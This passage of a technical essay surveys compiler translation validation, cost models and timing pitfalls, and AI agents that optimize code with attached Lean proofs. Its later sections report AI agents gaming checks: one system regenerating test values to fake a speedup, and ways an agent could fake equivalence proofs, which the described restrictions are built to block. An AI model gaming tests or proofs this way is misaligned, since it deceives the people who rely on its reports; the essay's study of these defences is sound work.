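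The equation t = 12·i is the loop's invariant. Without it, a validator would have no information about t and couldn't show that the printed numbers match. CompCert's proofs use the same kind of relation, but people found one that works for every source program, whereas a validator has to find one for each new pair of programs without human help.

Dahiya and Bansal's tool, described in *Black-box equivalence checking across compiler optimizations*, guesses far more relations between the old program's values and the new one's than will hold, using =, <, >, ≤ and ≥, then discards those it can't prove. In the example, it might guess that i = t at the top of the loop. This is true on entry, when both are 0, but after one pass i is 1 and t is 12, so the tool would drop the guess. The proof of one guess may rely on another that gets dropped, so the tool repeats the check until every remaining guess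 is provable. A bad guess wastes time but can't make the tool accept a wrong program.

If both programs in the example are written in C with signed integers, the new program can overflow when the old one doesn't, and signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C. For n = 178,956,971, the last number printed is 2,147,483,640, which just fits in a 32-bit signed integer. The new program then adds another 12, although it never prints the result. A validator for C would have to reject this version. The compiler can avoid the problem by using an addition that wraps around.

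### How often validators succeed

Dahiya and Bansal report that Necula's validator succeeded about 87% of the time when GCC compiled itself and the Linux kernel. It checked the code after each of five passes, so each comparison covered only one kind of change. Most failures came from loop unrolling, which the validator didn't support. Unrolling copies a loop's body several times to reduce the number of jumps.

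Dahiya and Bansal's tool compares unoptimized machine code directly with the final optimized code, without information about which optimizations the compiler applied. They tested 26,007 pairs of functions, mostly from SPEC programs, compiled by GCC, Clang, Intel's compiler and CompCert. With a limit of five hours per pair, the tool proved 76% of the pairs equivalent at optimization level `-O2` and 72% at `-O3`. These rates exclude the 4% of functions that contained unsupported instructions. Dahiya and Bansal also avoided programs with much floating-point arithmetic, and turned off inlining and optimizations that exploit signed overflow.

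Most failures were timeouts. The pass rate was much higher for small functions, at 97% for those of up to 105 lines of assembly code. Half of the successful proofs took 8.5 seconds or less.

This method cannot verify some optimizations, however long the solver runs. The relation has to follow both programs through their loops in step, so it can't handle an optimization that changes the order in which a loop visits the elements of a table. It may also fail if the compiler replaces a whole loop with a formula, such as n(n+1)/2 for the sum of the first n numbers.

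### Alive2 and undefined behaviour

Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is a validator for LLVM's intermediate language. It translates both the original and optimized versions of a function into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. It represents an integer as a bit-vector, a pointer as the number of a memory block and a position inside it, and memory as an array of bytes. Where two branches meet, it combines their results into a single if-then-else expression.

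LLVM's undefined behaviour is the hard part, because it comes in several strengths. Division by zero is the strongest kind, and anything may happen after it. A milder kind produces a value called poison. For example, LLVM can mark an addition as never overflowing, and if it does overflow, the result is poison. Poison spreads through later arithmetic but causes undefined behaviour only if the program uses it in certain ways, such as branching on it. Alive2 therefore stores each variable's value with a flag that records whether it is poison. It also records whether the function has already triggered the strongest kind of undefined behaviour. LLVM also has undef, a value that may differ at each use, so Alive2 creates a new unknown every time the program reads an undef variable.

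When a program can have undefined behaviour, the check should be whether the new version is an allowed replacement for the old one, not whether the two are equivalent. Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* gives the example of a function that returns x/y for 16-bit integers. The new version returns 8888 if y is 0 and x/y otherwise. The two aren't equivalent, but the replacement is allowed because the old function's behaviour is undefined for y = 0. Replacing the new version with the old one is wrong, since a caller could rely on getting 8888, and Alive2 returns y = 0 as a counterexample.

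So Alive2 checks refinement. Leaving out some preconditions, the formula is:

∀ I, O: (∃ N′: new(I, N′) = O) ⇒ (∃ N: old(I, N) ⊒ O)

Here I is the input, O is an outcome of the new function, and N and N′ are the choices that the language leaves open, such as the value of an undef. The symbol ⊒ means "the same as or more defined than", so every outcome of the new function must be one the old function could have produced, or a more defined version of one. Alive2 uses Z3 to search for a counterexample through a series of smaller queries. One checks whether the new function can return poison when the old one returned an ordinary number.

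One bug it found in LLVM involved a sum of four 8-bit numbers. The original code added them from left to right, a + b + c + d, and marked each addition as never overflowing. LLVM changed this to (a + c) + (b + d), which a processor can compute with fewer instructions, and kept the marks. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original running totals are 0, 100 and 0, which all fit in a signed 8-bit number. The new code computes 100 + 100 = 200, which doesn't fit, so the result is poison. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by removing the marks from the new additions.

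### Bugs in tests that passed

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests, about 36,000 of which cover optimizations at this level. LLVM was passing these tests, but Alive2 reported 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen came from errors in Alive2 or from tests that fail whenever an outside tool runs them. Others were already known. The team reported 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared. In a talk on LLVM's memory model, Lopes, Lee and colleagues put the total at 50 and said more than 100 LLVM patches had used Alive2.

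The tests had missed these bugs because most only check for a particular piece of text in the optimized code. Lopes and Regehr explain that a test for replacing division with a shift might check only that a shift is present. Such a test would accept the bare shift for x/2.

Many of the disputes were about what LLVM's language means. Different parts of the compiler relied on different rules for how poison behaves in an instruction that chooses between two values, and as a result the compiler had miscompiled real programs. The team had to get LLVM's developers to agree on one rule before anyone could say which optimizations were wrong. The work led to eight changes to the language's manual.

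Alive2 was less successful on complete programs. Lopes and colleagues compiled five, including the database SQLite, and used Alive2 to compare functions before and after optimization passes. In total, it validated 5,364 of about 24,400 pairs in which the function had changed, or 22%, and reported 84 violations. More than half of the pairs used features that Alive2 didn't support, and it ran out of time or memory on most of the others it failed to validate. Raising the solver's limit from one minute per query to five added less than 5% to the number proved correct.

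### What bounded unrolling leaves unchecked

Alive2 copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times instead of looking for loop invariants, and it ignores any execution that would need more passes. This makes the problem finite, but Alive2 misses errors that appear only after more passes. The faulty C version of the multiplication loop overflows on pass 178,956,971, so a validator of this kind would need nearly 179 million copies of the body to find the overflow. With the invariant, a solver can find it immediately, because it can start from any i and t with t = 12·i.

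An ordinary optimization such as vectorization can combine 32 passes of the old loop into one pass of the new loop, so checking two new passes takes 64 copies of the old loop's body.

Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 LLVM bugs that other people had reported, and it caught 29. One of the seven it missed needed about 2¹⁶ passes, and another involved an infinite loop. It missed the other five because it modeled function calls as never changing the caller's local variables, even when the called function has their addresses.

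These gaps are reasonable in a tool for finding bugs, since developers soon stop reading reports that are often false. But a self-improving system can tolerate rejecting a good change more easily than accepting a bad one, so it would have to treat "correct up to 64 passes" as unproved unless something else limits the loop to that many. It would also depend on Z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could produce wrong answers.

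### Letting the optimizer write the proof

A validator has to reconstruct why an optimization is correct, although the optimizer often has this information already. *Credible Compilation* (Rinard, 1999) proposed that the compiler output its code with a proof that a simple checker could verify. Crellvm applies this idea to LLVM.

Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Crellvm*, illustrate it with a program that computes x = a + 1 and later y = x + 2. LLVM changes the second line to y = a + 3, which no longer has to wait for x. The proof keeps a list of variables that may differ between the two programs, and it starts out empty:

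1. When LLVM finds the definition of x, the added code records the fact x = a + 1 and keeps it up to the changed line.
2. After that line, y goes on the list because the two programs computed it differently.
3. The proof applies the associative law to the old program: y = (a + 1) + 2 = a + 3.
4. Both programs now have y = a + 3, and a isn't on the list, so y comes off it.

Only the checker has to be correct. Kang and colleagues used Coq to prove that it is, except for most of its 221 rules of inference. They proved the nine main rules, but the other 212, mostly rules of arithmetic, have to be trusted without proof.

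Crellvm covered three major LLVM optimizations, one of them only partly, and 158 small rewrites. Of 2.3 million validations, 75% succeeded, 25% involved features that Crellvm didn't support, and 464 failed. All the failures came from four bugs in LLVM.

In one bug, LLVM miscompiled a loop that reads a variable, passes its value to a function and then sets the variable to 42. The value passed should have been undefined in the first iteration and 42 in every later one, but LLVM passed undef every time. Tests on the original program had missed the bug because the function ignored that argument.

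Compilation took about four minutes. Validation took 123 hours of processor time, 1,700 times as long, but the work divides easily among processors, and 96 threads finished it in about three hours.

### Proving a rule once

If an optimizer applies the same rule thousands of times, proving the rule once takes less work than proving each use. Alive, the predecessor of Alive2, checks a rule for every value of its constants and every integer width up to 64 bits. *Practical Verification of Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (Lopes, Menendez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a rule that replaces (x ⊕ −1) + C with (C − 1) − x. The rule is correct because x ⊕ −1 flips all the bits of x, which gives −x − 1. Alive can't handle loops, but it found 23 new bugs in LLVM's small rewrites and can turn a proved rule into C++ code for the compiler.

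Kundu, Tatlock and Lerner, in *Proving Optimizations Correct using Parameterized Program Equivalence*, extend the idea to rules that contain unknown pieces of code. One of their rules, slightly simplified, starts the next pass of a loop early:

```
old                        new
I = 0                      I = 0
while I < E:               S1
    S1                     while I < E - 1:
    S2                         S2
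    I = I + 1                  I = I + 1
                               S1
                           S2
                           I = I + 1
```

S1 and S2 can be any statements that don't change I or E. With E = 3, both programs run S1, S2, S1, S2, S1, S2. Together with a second rule that reorders statements, this rule lets a processor work on parts of several passes through the loop at once.

The proof doesn't depend on what S1 does. If both programs run S1 from the same state, they end in the same state, so the checker can match the two programs wherever an unknown statement begins. The rule also requires E to be positive, because if E is 0, the old program never runs S1 but the new one runs it once.

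Once an optimization rule is proved, the compiler only has to check that the rule's conditions hold each time it uses the rule. The analysis that checks them must be correct too, or the proof doesn't apply. Kundu and colleagues proved rules for many loop optimizations, including some that change the order of a loop's iterations, which they handle with a separate theorem. If their tool can't prove a rule in advance, the compiler can use the same tool to check each result.

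### When a check fails

If a check fails, the compiler can keep the old code, which is still correct but may run more slowly than the optimized code. A failed check is a bigger problem when the user needs the translation, such as when turning source code into machine code for the first time. Kundu and colleagues point out that it's unclear what a programmer should do if a compiler can't validate its own output.

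When validation fails, the speed lost depends on how much optimization the compiler discards. If it validates each pass, it can undo one pass and keep the others. If it compares only the first and last versions of a function, it has to keep or discard all the changes to that function, but it can accept a sequence in which a later pass repairs an earlier mistake. The lost improvements are also unlikely to be typical, because validators have the most trouble with long functions and heavily rearranged loops, where a good optimizer may have the most to gain.

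An optimizer proved correct in advance, like CompCert's, loses no optimizations to failed checks and adds no checking time to a compilation. But people can't change it without repairing the proof. A system that validated each output instead could replace its whole optimizer without a new proof, as long as it kept the checker. It would run the checks only when it changed its code, and a few hours of checking may be acceptable for a program that will run for months.

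This makes validation well suited to language models, whose rewrites come with no guarantee of correctness. Like LPG, LLM-Vectorizer uses Alive2 to check a model's output, in this case loops rewritten to process several array elements at once. LLM-VeriOpt also uses the checker's results as a training signal, so the model learns to propose rewrites that pass. A gap in the checker then matters more than it does with an ordinary compiler. If Alive2 unrolls a loop 64 times, a rewrite that first goes wrong on iteration 65 earns the same reward as a correct one, and training could make such rewrites more common.

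## How is it shown that the new program is faster?

Alive2 will accept a rewrite that runs at half the speed of the original, because it checks outputs and effects but not running time. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) combined Alive2 with a language model to perform lazification, which postpones calculating a function's argument until the function needs it. This saves work if the function rarely uses the argument, but if the function nearly always uses it, the program saves little and has to run extra code to track the postponed calculation.

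The model learned from the output of Wyvern, a compiler pass that uses hand-written rules to choose where lazification is worthwhile. It then rewrote programs from LLVM's test suite and received diagnostics whenever a rewrite failed. Nineteen programs failed at first, and all passed within nine rounds of correction.

The accepted programs took 0.218 seconds on average, compared with 0.110 seconds for Wyvern's versions, and only 9.8% were faster than Wyvern's. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to a subset of slow programs, but the median time was also about 75% higher. These figures don't compare the accepted programs with the originals, so the model may still have made some programs faster.

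An optimizer can check whether a rewrite is faster by predicting the running time with a cost model, timing both programs, or looking for a proof about the number of steps. Prediction takes the least computation but is the least reliable of the three.

### Cost models

The simplest cost model counts instructions. Souper's model gives slow instructions more weight, but only roughly. Ishimwe and colleagues report that it assigns 1 cycle to an addition and 3 to a signed division. According to Godbolt's figures, a signed division can take up to a hundred cycles on older processors.

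Sasnauskas and colleagues describe other ways counting goes wrong. To test whether a number is odd, LLVM's code isolates the lowest bit and compares it with zero. Souper found a single instruction that does the same job, but LLVM's developers prefer the longer form by convention, and their optimizer turns the short form back into it. Replacing code can also add work, because the old instructions have to stay if another part of the program still needs one of their intermediate values. *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020) points out that Souper can also miss improvements that depend on the target machine's instructions, because it makes its estimates on LLVM's intermediate code.

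STOKE adds up the average latencies of the instructions, meaning the number of cycles before each result is ready. This handles slow instructions better but ignores the fact that processors run several instructions at once. Consider two ways to add four numbers:

- ((a + b) + c) + d
- (a + b) + (c + d)

Both versions use three additions, so adding up the latencies gives three cycles for each. The first version does take three cycles because each addition has to wait for the one before it, but the second takes only two because the processor can compute a + b and c + d at the same time. Since STOKE's estimate is rough, it times its best candidates before choosing one.

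Throughput predictors such as llvm-mca and uiCA model this overlap to estimate how many cycles a short piece of code without jumps takes when it runs repeatedly. Ithemal, published in 2019, makes this estimate with a neural network trained on measured timings, and its developers reported less than half the error of llvm-mca. In 2022 Andreas Abel and Jan Reineke, who developed uiCA, reported that earlier predictors had average errors of 9% to 36%, while uiCA's predictions for recent Intel processors were usually within 1% of the measured value.

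An average error of 9% is too large for judging the 1–5% speedups that Bansal and Aiken found on complete programs. An error of 1% might be small enough, but it applies only to short blocks whose data is already in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor.

Suppose a program adds up a large table of 32-bit integers, which memory holds row by row. Processors typically fetch memory in lines of 64 bytes, or 16 integers. A program that reads along the rows fetches a new line for every 16 integers, while one that reads down the columns fetches a new line for every integer if the table is too large for the cache. Both versions perform the same additions and return the same sum, so they are equivalent and have the same instruction count, but the second fetches 16 times as many lines.

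### What Souper's 38% measures

Ishimwe and colleagues found that compiling the SPEC CPU 2017 programs with Souper took about 37 hours, even with all the programs compiled in parallel. They write in their introduction that this cut running time by 38%. In their evaluation, however, the 38% is the fall in Souper's estimate of instruction costs, on samples of up to 2,000 fragments per program. The figure is therefore a prediction from the cost model described above, and the programs may have sped up by much less. Sasnauskas and colleagues did time the SPEC programs in an earlier test, and more of them became slower than faster.

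Processing the sampled fragments took 654 hours, and Souper improved 1,042 of them, or about one every 38 minutes. Another 6,897 timed out. If each of those ran for the full five minutes allowed, together they took about 575 of the 654 hours, so most of the computing time went into unfinished searches.

Much of this extra compilation time is spent only once, because Souper can store its results. Sasnauskas and colleagues report that a first compilation often takes 5 to 25 times as long as usual. With the results stored, compiling LLVM took about nine minutes, compared with eight without Souper.

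### Timing candidates on the real machine

CryptOpt, which Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues present in *CryptOpt* (2023), doesn't use a cost model. It optimizes arithmetic on very large numbers, which secure web connections and Bitcoin signatures depend on. This code has no branches or loops, but one function can run to more than a thousand instructions. CryptOpt starts with code from Fiat Cryptography, a system that generates such arithmetic with a proof of correctness, and translates it into x86-64 machine instructions:

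1. It generates a random but correct translation.
2. It makes a small random change, either moving an operation to another place where its inputs are available or using a different instruction for it.
3. It times both versions on the target processor and keeps the new one unless it is slower.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tried 200,000 changes.

A poor starting point can spoil such a search, so CryptOpt tries 1,000 changes from each of 20 starting points, then continues with the best one for the remaining 180,000 changes.

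In one small example, two changes cut the code from 17 instructions to 11. In the original order, the program had to save the carry from one addition in a register while another addition ran. Moving the addition that needed the carry forward let it use the carry immediately.

A separate checker then proves that the final version is equivalent to Fiat Cryptography's code. It runs both programs symbolically and stores the resulting expressions in an e-graph, where matching outputs must end up in the same group. Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker correct in Coq. Checking took between 0.06 seconds and just over five minutes per function.

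Across ten Intel and AMD processors, CryptOpt's code was on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. It was 1.04 times as fast as the hand-written assembly in Bitcoin's cryptographic library, but that result came without a proof because the checker had no matching Fiat code. Generating and checking 18 functions took 20 to 40 hours on each machine. When a new processor comes out, CryptOpt can run again without the new hardware data that a cost model would need.

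Speeding up a function may make little difference to the speed of the whole program. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) gives 19,000 lines of equivalence proofs for 15 pairs of cryptographic routines. Throughput rose by up to 38% for the basic arithmetic but by at most 23% for the larger operations that use it, even with further improvements to how they use memory. Ye and colleagues similarly found smaller gains for whole applications than for single functions.

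### How timings mislead

Kuepper and colleagues found timing "surprisingly difficult to get right". CryptOpt runs the two versions many times in a random order and compares their median running times, because noise could otherwise make the search switch back and forth between versions that are equally fast.

Repeating a measurement doesn't help if something in the setup favours one program every time. In 2009 Todd Mytkowicz and colleagues showed that the size of a user's environment variables can do this. These variables hold settings such as the user's name, and the operating system places them in memory next to the program's stack. A longer name can therefore shift the stack, which changes how the program's data lines up with the cache. The order in which the linker joins compiled files has a similar effect on the program's code. Depending on such details, GCC's `-O3` could appear faster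 or slower than `-O2`.

Charlie Curtsinger and Emery Berger built Stabilizer, published in 2013, to remove this bias. It repeatedly moves a program's code, stack and other data to random places while the program runs, so that no single layout decides the result. They used it to test LLVM's optimizations and found that the difference in speed between `-O2` and `-O3` across the SPEC programs was indistinguishable from noise.

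A program can appear faster than an identical copy of itself. Ye and colleagues cite trials from PIE, a project that trains language models to speed up code. Across 500 pairs of identical programs, the second program appeared 1.12 times as fast as the first on average, and 1.91 times as fast in the top 5% of pairs. Averaging ratios may explain part of this. If a program takes one second in one run and two in the other, its speedup is 2 or ½ depending on which run came first, and these average 1.25. The geometric mean, which Ye and colleagues use for their own results, would be 1.

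Their median speedup on 189 standalone functions was 1.117, about the same as PIE's false average, so the timing method matters a lot. They ran each pair of programs on one processor core after a warm-up, in nine trials with alternating order, and compared the medians. This guards against the machine gradually slowing down. It protects less against the bias that Mytkowicz found, because each program may keep the same favourable or unfavourable layout in all nine trials.

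Random timing errors are a bigger problem when an optimizer picks the fastest of many candidates. Suppose it times 100 equally fast candidates, and the random error has a standard deviation of 2%. The best of them will typically look about 5% faster than the average. The optimizer has to time that candidate again, because the first timing is biased in its favour.

### Proofs about cost

A proof about a program's speed needs something definite to count. Sands's improvement theorem counts function calls. In 2021, Maximilian Haslbeck and Peter Lammich worked much closer to machine code, proving upper bounds on how many LLVM instructions of each type a program executes.

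The proof counts each kind of operation separately. For a sorting algorithm, it might first count how many pairs of items are compared. When a later step turns comparisons into LLVM code, the proof states which instructions each comparison requires, such as two loads and one integer comparison. If the algorithm makes at most 1,000 comparisons, that part of the program executes at most 2,000 loads and 1,000 integer comparisons. A proof using this method shows that a practical sorting program needs on the order of n log n steps to sort n items. The program still had to be run to find that it was about as fast as the GNU C++ library's.

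Upper limits alone don't prove that one program is faster than another. Binary search needs at most 20 comparisons in a sorted list of a million items, but if the wanted item comes first, linear search finds it in one. To prove a speedup on a given input, we need an upper limit for the new program that is below a lower limit for the old one. Binary search isn't faster on every input, so the theorem needs an assumption about which inputs are likely. If every position is equally likely, for example, linear search takes about 500,000 comparisons on average.

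Some proofs do establish running time in clock cycles. CerCo, a European project that ran from 2010 to 2013, developed a C compiler that returns a copy of the source code annotated with the exact number of cycles each part takes. The compiler targeted the 8051, a microcontroller from 1980 on which each instruction takes a fixed number of cycles.

Limits on memory use can be easier to prove than limits on running time. In 2014 Quentin Carbonneaux and colleagues extended CompCert so that a limit on stack space proved for a C program also holds for the compiled code.

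Makers of aircraft and cars need to know that a control program always meets its deadline. Worst-case timing analysis sets upper bounds on the number of passes through each loop and the time for each stretch of code, then uses them to find the slowest path. The resulting estimate is deliberately pessimistic. A rewrite that lowers it leaves more margin before the deadline but may make ordinary runs slower.

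### Why nobody proves the time on a laptop

On an ordinary processor, a load takes about four cycles if the data is in the nearest cache and often more than 200 if it has to come from main memory. Where the data is depends on what this program and others have read recently. Processors also execute speculatively, which means they predict which way a branch will go and start on the code that follows. A wrong prediction typically delays the program by 15 to 20 cycles.

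Proving the running time in seconds would require a formal model of the caches, the guessing mechanism, interruptions by the operating system and changes in clock speed. Manufacturers don't publish their designs in that much detail. Assuming that every load comes from main memory would give an upper limit perhaps 50 times too high, and on some processors the program could still take longer than that. In 1999 Thomas Lundqvist and Per Stenström showed that finding data in the cache can make a program slower, because it changes the order in which the processor runs the instructions that follow.

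One can avoid the hardware by proving how the number of steps grows with the input, but then a "faster" program may be slower at the sizes people use. Volker Strassen's method for multiplying n×n matrices, published in 1969, takes on the order of n^2.81 steps, and the standard method takes on the order of n³. If Strassen's method divides the matrices all the way down to single numbers, the exact counts of additions and multiplications are:

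| n | Standard method | Strassen's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 25 |
| 64 | 520,192 | 798,967 |
| 512 | 268,173,312 | 280,902,385 |
| 1,024 | 2,146,435,072 | 1,971,035,287 |

When n is a power of two, Strassen's method first needs fewer operations than the standard method at n = 1,024, where it saves about 8%. It also moves more intermediate results through memory, which can easily take more time than the saved operations would have. Practical versions therefore switch to the standard method once the blocks are small, and programmers find the best size for the switch by timing.

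### Equivalent programs that leak secrets

Two programs that check a password can give the same answer for every guess and still differ in security. One compares all the characters before it answers, and the other stops at the first wrong one. An attacker who can time the second program precisely can find the password one character at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that timing can reveal cryptographic keys in a similar way.

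An optimizer for speed will prefer a version that stops early, and an equivalence proof won't prevent the change if its definition of observable behaviour leaves out running time. Cryptographers write constant-time code, in which neither the branches nor the memory addresses depend on secrets, so that running time doesn't reveal them. Compilers can undo this protection. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (2023) reports that Fiat Cryptography added a marker to stop C compilers from inserting conditional jumps into such code.

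CryptOpt's theorem covers results in memory and registers, not timing. But its checker rejects all jumps and accepts only memory addresses at fixed distances from known starting points, which rules out the usual timing leaks. A more general solution is to treat the sequence of branches and memory addresses as part of a program's observable behaviour, so that the two password checkers are no longer equivalent. In 2020 Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a version of CompCert with a proof that constant-time source code stays constant-time when compiled.

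### When the estimate is wrong

Unless a program's running time could leak secrets or the program must meet deadlines, a wrong estimate of its speed does limited harm. The optimizer installs a slower program, but the equivalence proof still holds and the answers stay the same. The cost model and the timer therefore don't have to be in the trusted base.

If the optimizer tunes its code to the inputs used for timing, the measured gain may disappear on other inputs. Ye and colleagues point out that seeing the timing inputs can affect which cases run fast but not whether the replacement is correct.

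For a Gödel machine, a halved running time was one of the premises of the proof. A system that measured the time instead would sometimes accept a change that made it slower. A hundred such changes, each adding 1% to the running time, would make it 2.7 times as long. The system can guard against this by keeping its earlier versions and occasionally timing the current one against them. Because all the versions are provably equivalent, it can return to the fastest without a new proof.

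## What have AI agents optimized with a proof attached, and what goes wrong without one?

Coding agents can speed up a program by replacing its whole algorithm, which goes well beyond what rewrite rules and superoptimizers do. People usually check the results with tests, but an agent rewarded for speed may learn to pass the tests without doing the work. Ye and colleagues mention Jitskit, a system that seemed to achieve a sixfold speedup but had regenerated the test values instead of storing them. In their own experiments, they accepted a faster program only if it came with a Lean proof that it is equivalent to the old one.

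The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, has no access to the inputs used for timing. Lean's error messages and unproved goals guide its search. If a fast version is hard to verify, the agent can prove a supporting lemma first or change the program to make the proof easier.

### Preventing fake proofs

Lean's checker only confirms that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in front of it. An agent that could edit those definitions might replace the slow reference with a copy of its own program, and f = f′ would then be trivially true. Ye and colleagues therefore insert the agent's work into a fresh copy of the repository, where every existing definition must stay identical to the last byte. They also apply these restrictions:

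- The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a new axiom that simply states f = f′, and also `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
- The agent may not attach different compiled code to a definition. Lean normally permits this, but it would let the agent prove one program correct and have another one timed.
- The proof may not use `native_decide`, a shortcut that settles a claim by running compiled code instead of giving the checker a proof.
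- The agent may not change what equality means for the types of data involved.

### An exponential recursion becomes a table

One of the test functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The subsequence's numbers must keep their order but needn't be next to each other in the list, so the answer for (2, 5, 3, 4) is 3, the length of (2, 3, 4).

The reference program considers taking or skipping each number. Its helper function L(list, p) remembers p, the last number it took. If the list consists of a number h followed by the rest, t, then:

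- L(list, p) is the larger of 1 + L(t, h) and L(t, p) if h > p or the program hasn't taken a number yet
- L(list, p) = L(t, p) otherwise

L is 0 for an empty list. On an increasing list of 30 numbers, the two calls per number create 2³⁰ branches, more than a billion.

The agent's program works backwards through the list and builds a table that stores, for each number, the length of the longest increasing subsequence starting there. A query Q(table, p) returns the largest length stored for any number greater than p, or 0 if there is none. For (2, 5, 3, 4), the program stores 1 for the 4, 2 for the 3, 1 for the 5 and 3 for the 2. For a list of 30 numbers, it looks at only 465 entries.

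To prove the programs equal, the agent had to connect a recursion that remembers the last number taken with a table of starting points. It isn't enough to claim that they agree when the program hasn't taken a number yet, because L immediately calls itself with other values of p. The agent proved a stronger lemma:

Q(table(list), p) = L(list, p), for every list and every p

The proof is by induction on the list. Both sides are 0 for an empty list. If the list is h followed by t, its table is the table for t plus one entry for h, with length 1 + Q(table(t), h). If h > p, or there is no p yet, the query returns the larger of this length and Q(table(t), p). Otherwise it returns Q(table(t), p). The lemma holds for t by the induction hypothesis, so we can replace each Q with the matching L, and the result is the definition of L. The theorem is the case where the program hasn't taken a number yet.

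On 261 test inputs, the running time fell from 1.424 seconds to about 0.0003 seconds, a speedup of 4,468 times.

### How much faster the proved programs were

The agent found faster versions with proofs for 156 of the 189 functions in Verina, a collection of small Lean programs. The geometric mean speedup was 1.851 and the median was 1.117, counting the 33 functions without an improvement as 1. Only 38 functions became more than twice as fast.

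A few very large speedups account for much of the mean. The largest, a factor of 128,292, came from replacing a loop that adds up numbers with a formula for the sum. Without that function and the subsequence example, the mean would be about 1.67. Verina's programs are also easy to speed up, because their authors cared about correctness and mostly used lists. In one case, the agent made a program 125 times as fast by storing the numbers in an array while keeping the same steps.

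Still, the agent wasn't limited to a fixed set of rewrites. One reference program found whole-number square roots by counting upwards until the square was too large. The agent made it 21 times as fast by calling a function from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, instead, and proved that the old loop gives the same answer. Burstall and Darlington's rules couldn't have produced this change, since they reduce recursion depth by at most a constant factor.

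Few complete applications exist in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built Aqueduct, a system of agents that translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. In 17 translated applications, the optimizing agent produced 92 proved rewrites with a geometric mean speedup of 1.864. One of the programs, Cheat, looks up short reference sheets by tag. The Lean translation cleaned up the requested tags again for every sheet, and the optimizing agent rewrote the function to do this once. The rewritten function was 5.45 times as fast as the translation and twice as fast as the Go original, which also repeated the cleanup.

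The applications as a whole gained less. Ye and colleagues timed three tasks in each, and 47 of the 51 became faster, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.120. A program speeds up by about this much when code that takes up 23% of its running time becomes 1.864 times as fast. The agent chose its targets by reading the source code, and it might have found better ones by measuring where each application spends its time.

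Nobody ran the same agent without the proof requirement, so the results don't show how many speedups it gave up because it couldn't prove them correct.

### What the Lean proofs leave out

The proofs show that the optimized Lean program equals the unoptimized Lean program. Only tests check whether either one behaves like the original C or Go code. Ye and colleagues translated 40 applications, and the translations passed 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. For 7zip, a large file archiver, the figure was 63%. If a translation leaves out a rarely used option, the optimized version leaves it out too, and the proof is still valid.

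The translations are also slower than the original programs. On average they took about 7.6 times as long to run before optimization and 6.8 times as long afterwards, and only three of the 51 tasks ran faster than in the original. For Rust programs, Ye and colleagues suggest using Aeneas, an existing tool that translates part of the language into Lean. An agent could then optimize the Rust code itself and prove that the Lean translations of the old and new versions are equal, although users would have to trust Aeneas to translate both correctly.

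Functions that read files or use the network were excluded because Lean doesn't define what those operations do. One could instead treat a program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it sends. Paradigm's researchers used a similar idea for calls to outside contracts.

### Speedups checked by tests

Most AI-driven optimization still relies on tests. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that writes short programs one machine instruction at a time. AlphaDev is rewarded when its programs give correct outputs on test inputs and when they are short or fast. Its programs sort three numbers in 17 instructions and five numbers in 42, compared with 18 and 46 in the best human programs. It removed one instruction by using the fact that min(A, B, C) equals min(A,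 B) if an earlier step has ensured that B ≤ C. LLVM's C++ library adopted its routines for sorting three, four and five numbers.

Tests can be as good as a proof for a problem this small. If a program only compares and copies numbers, its behavior depends only on their order. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so one test for each order covers every input.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on much larger programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and language models propose changes. The system keeps the highest-scoring programs that pass the evaluator's correctness checks, so a weak evaluator can let mistakes through.

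According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel for training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut training time by 1%. A kernel here is a routine that runs on many threads of a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip. Based on these figures, the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel used in many language models, by up to 32.5%, and simplified an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips.

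Each change needed a different kind of check. The training kernel multiplies large matrices, and AlphaEvolve changed only how it divides them into blocks. Any division that covers the whole calculation gives the same product, apart from rounding. For FlashAttention, AlphaEvolve's developers compared the new code with the old on random inputs, then had human experts review the final version. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that TPU designers validated the circuit after AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from it.

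### GPU kernels that pass their tests and are still wrong

Systems that generate GPU kernels in bulk usually rely on a weaker check than a proof. KernelBench, a common benchmark, runs a kernel on five random inputs of one fixed size. It accepts the kernel if every output differs from the reference value by no more than 0.01 plus 1% of that value.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, retested 2,638 kernels from a public set of training examples for language models. Each kernel had a recorded speedup, which they took to mean that it had passed the check used by the set's creators. They found that 1,043 kernels (39.5%) failed regardless of the tolerance chosen. Ye and colleagues cite this figure as a reason to require proofs.

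Most of these failures involve infinities or NaNs ("not a number", the result of calculations such as 0/0). In 868 of the 1,043 kernels, an input containing one of these didn't lead to the right infinities and NaNs in the output. For example, a kernel that should replace negative numbers with zero might return x when x > 0 and 0 otherwise. This works for every ordinary number, but NaN > 0 is false, so the kernel turns NaN into 0. The standard operation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, returns NaN. Engineers rely on NaNs to notice that training has gone wrong, and this kernel removes them.

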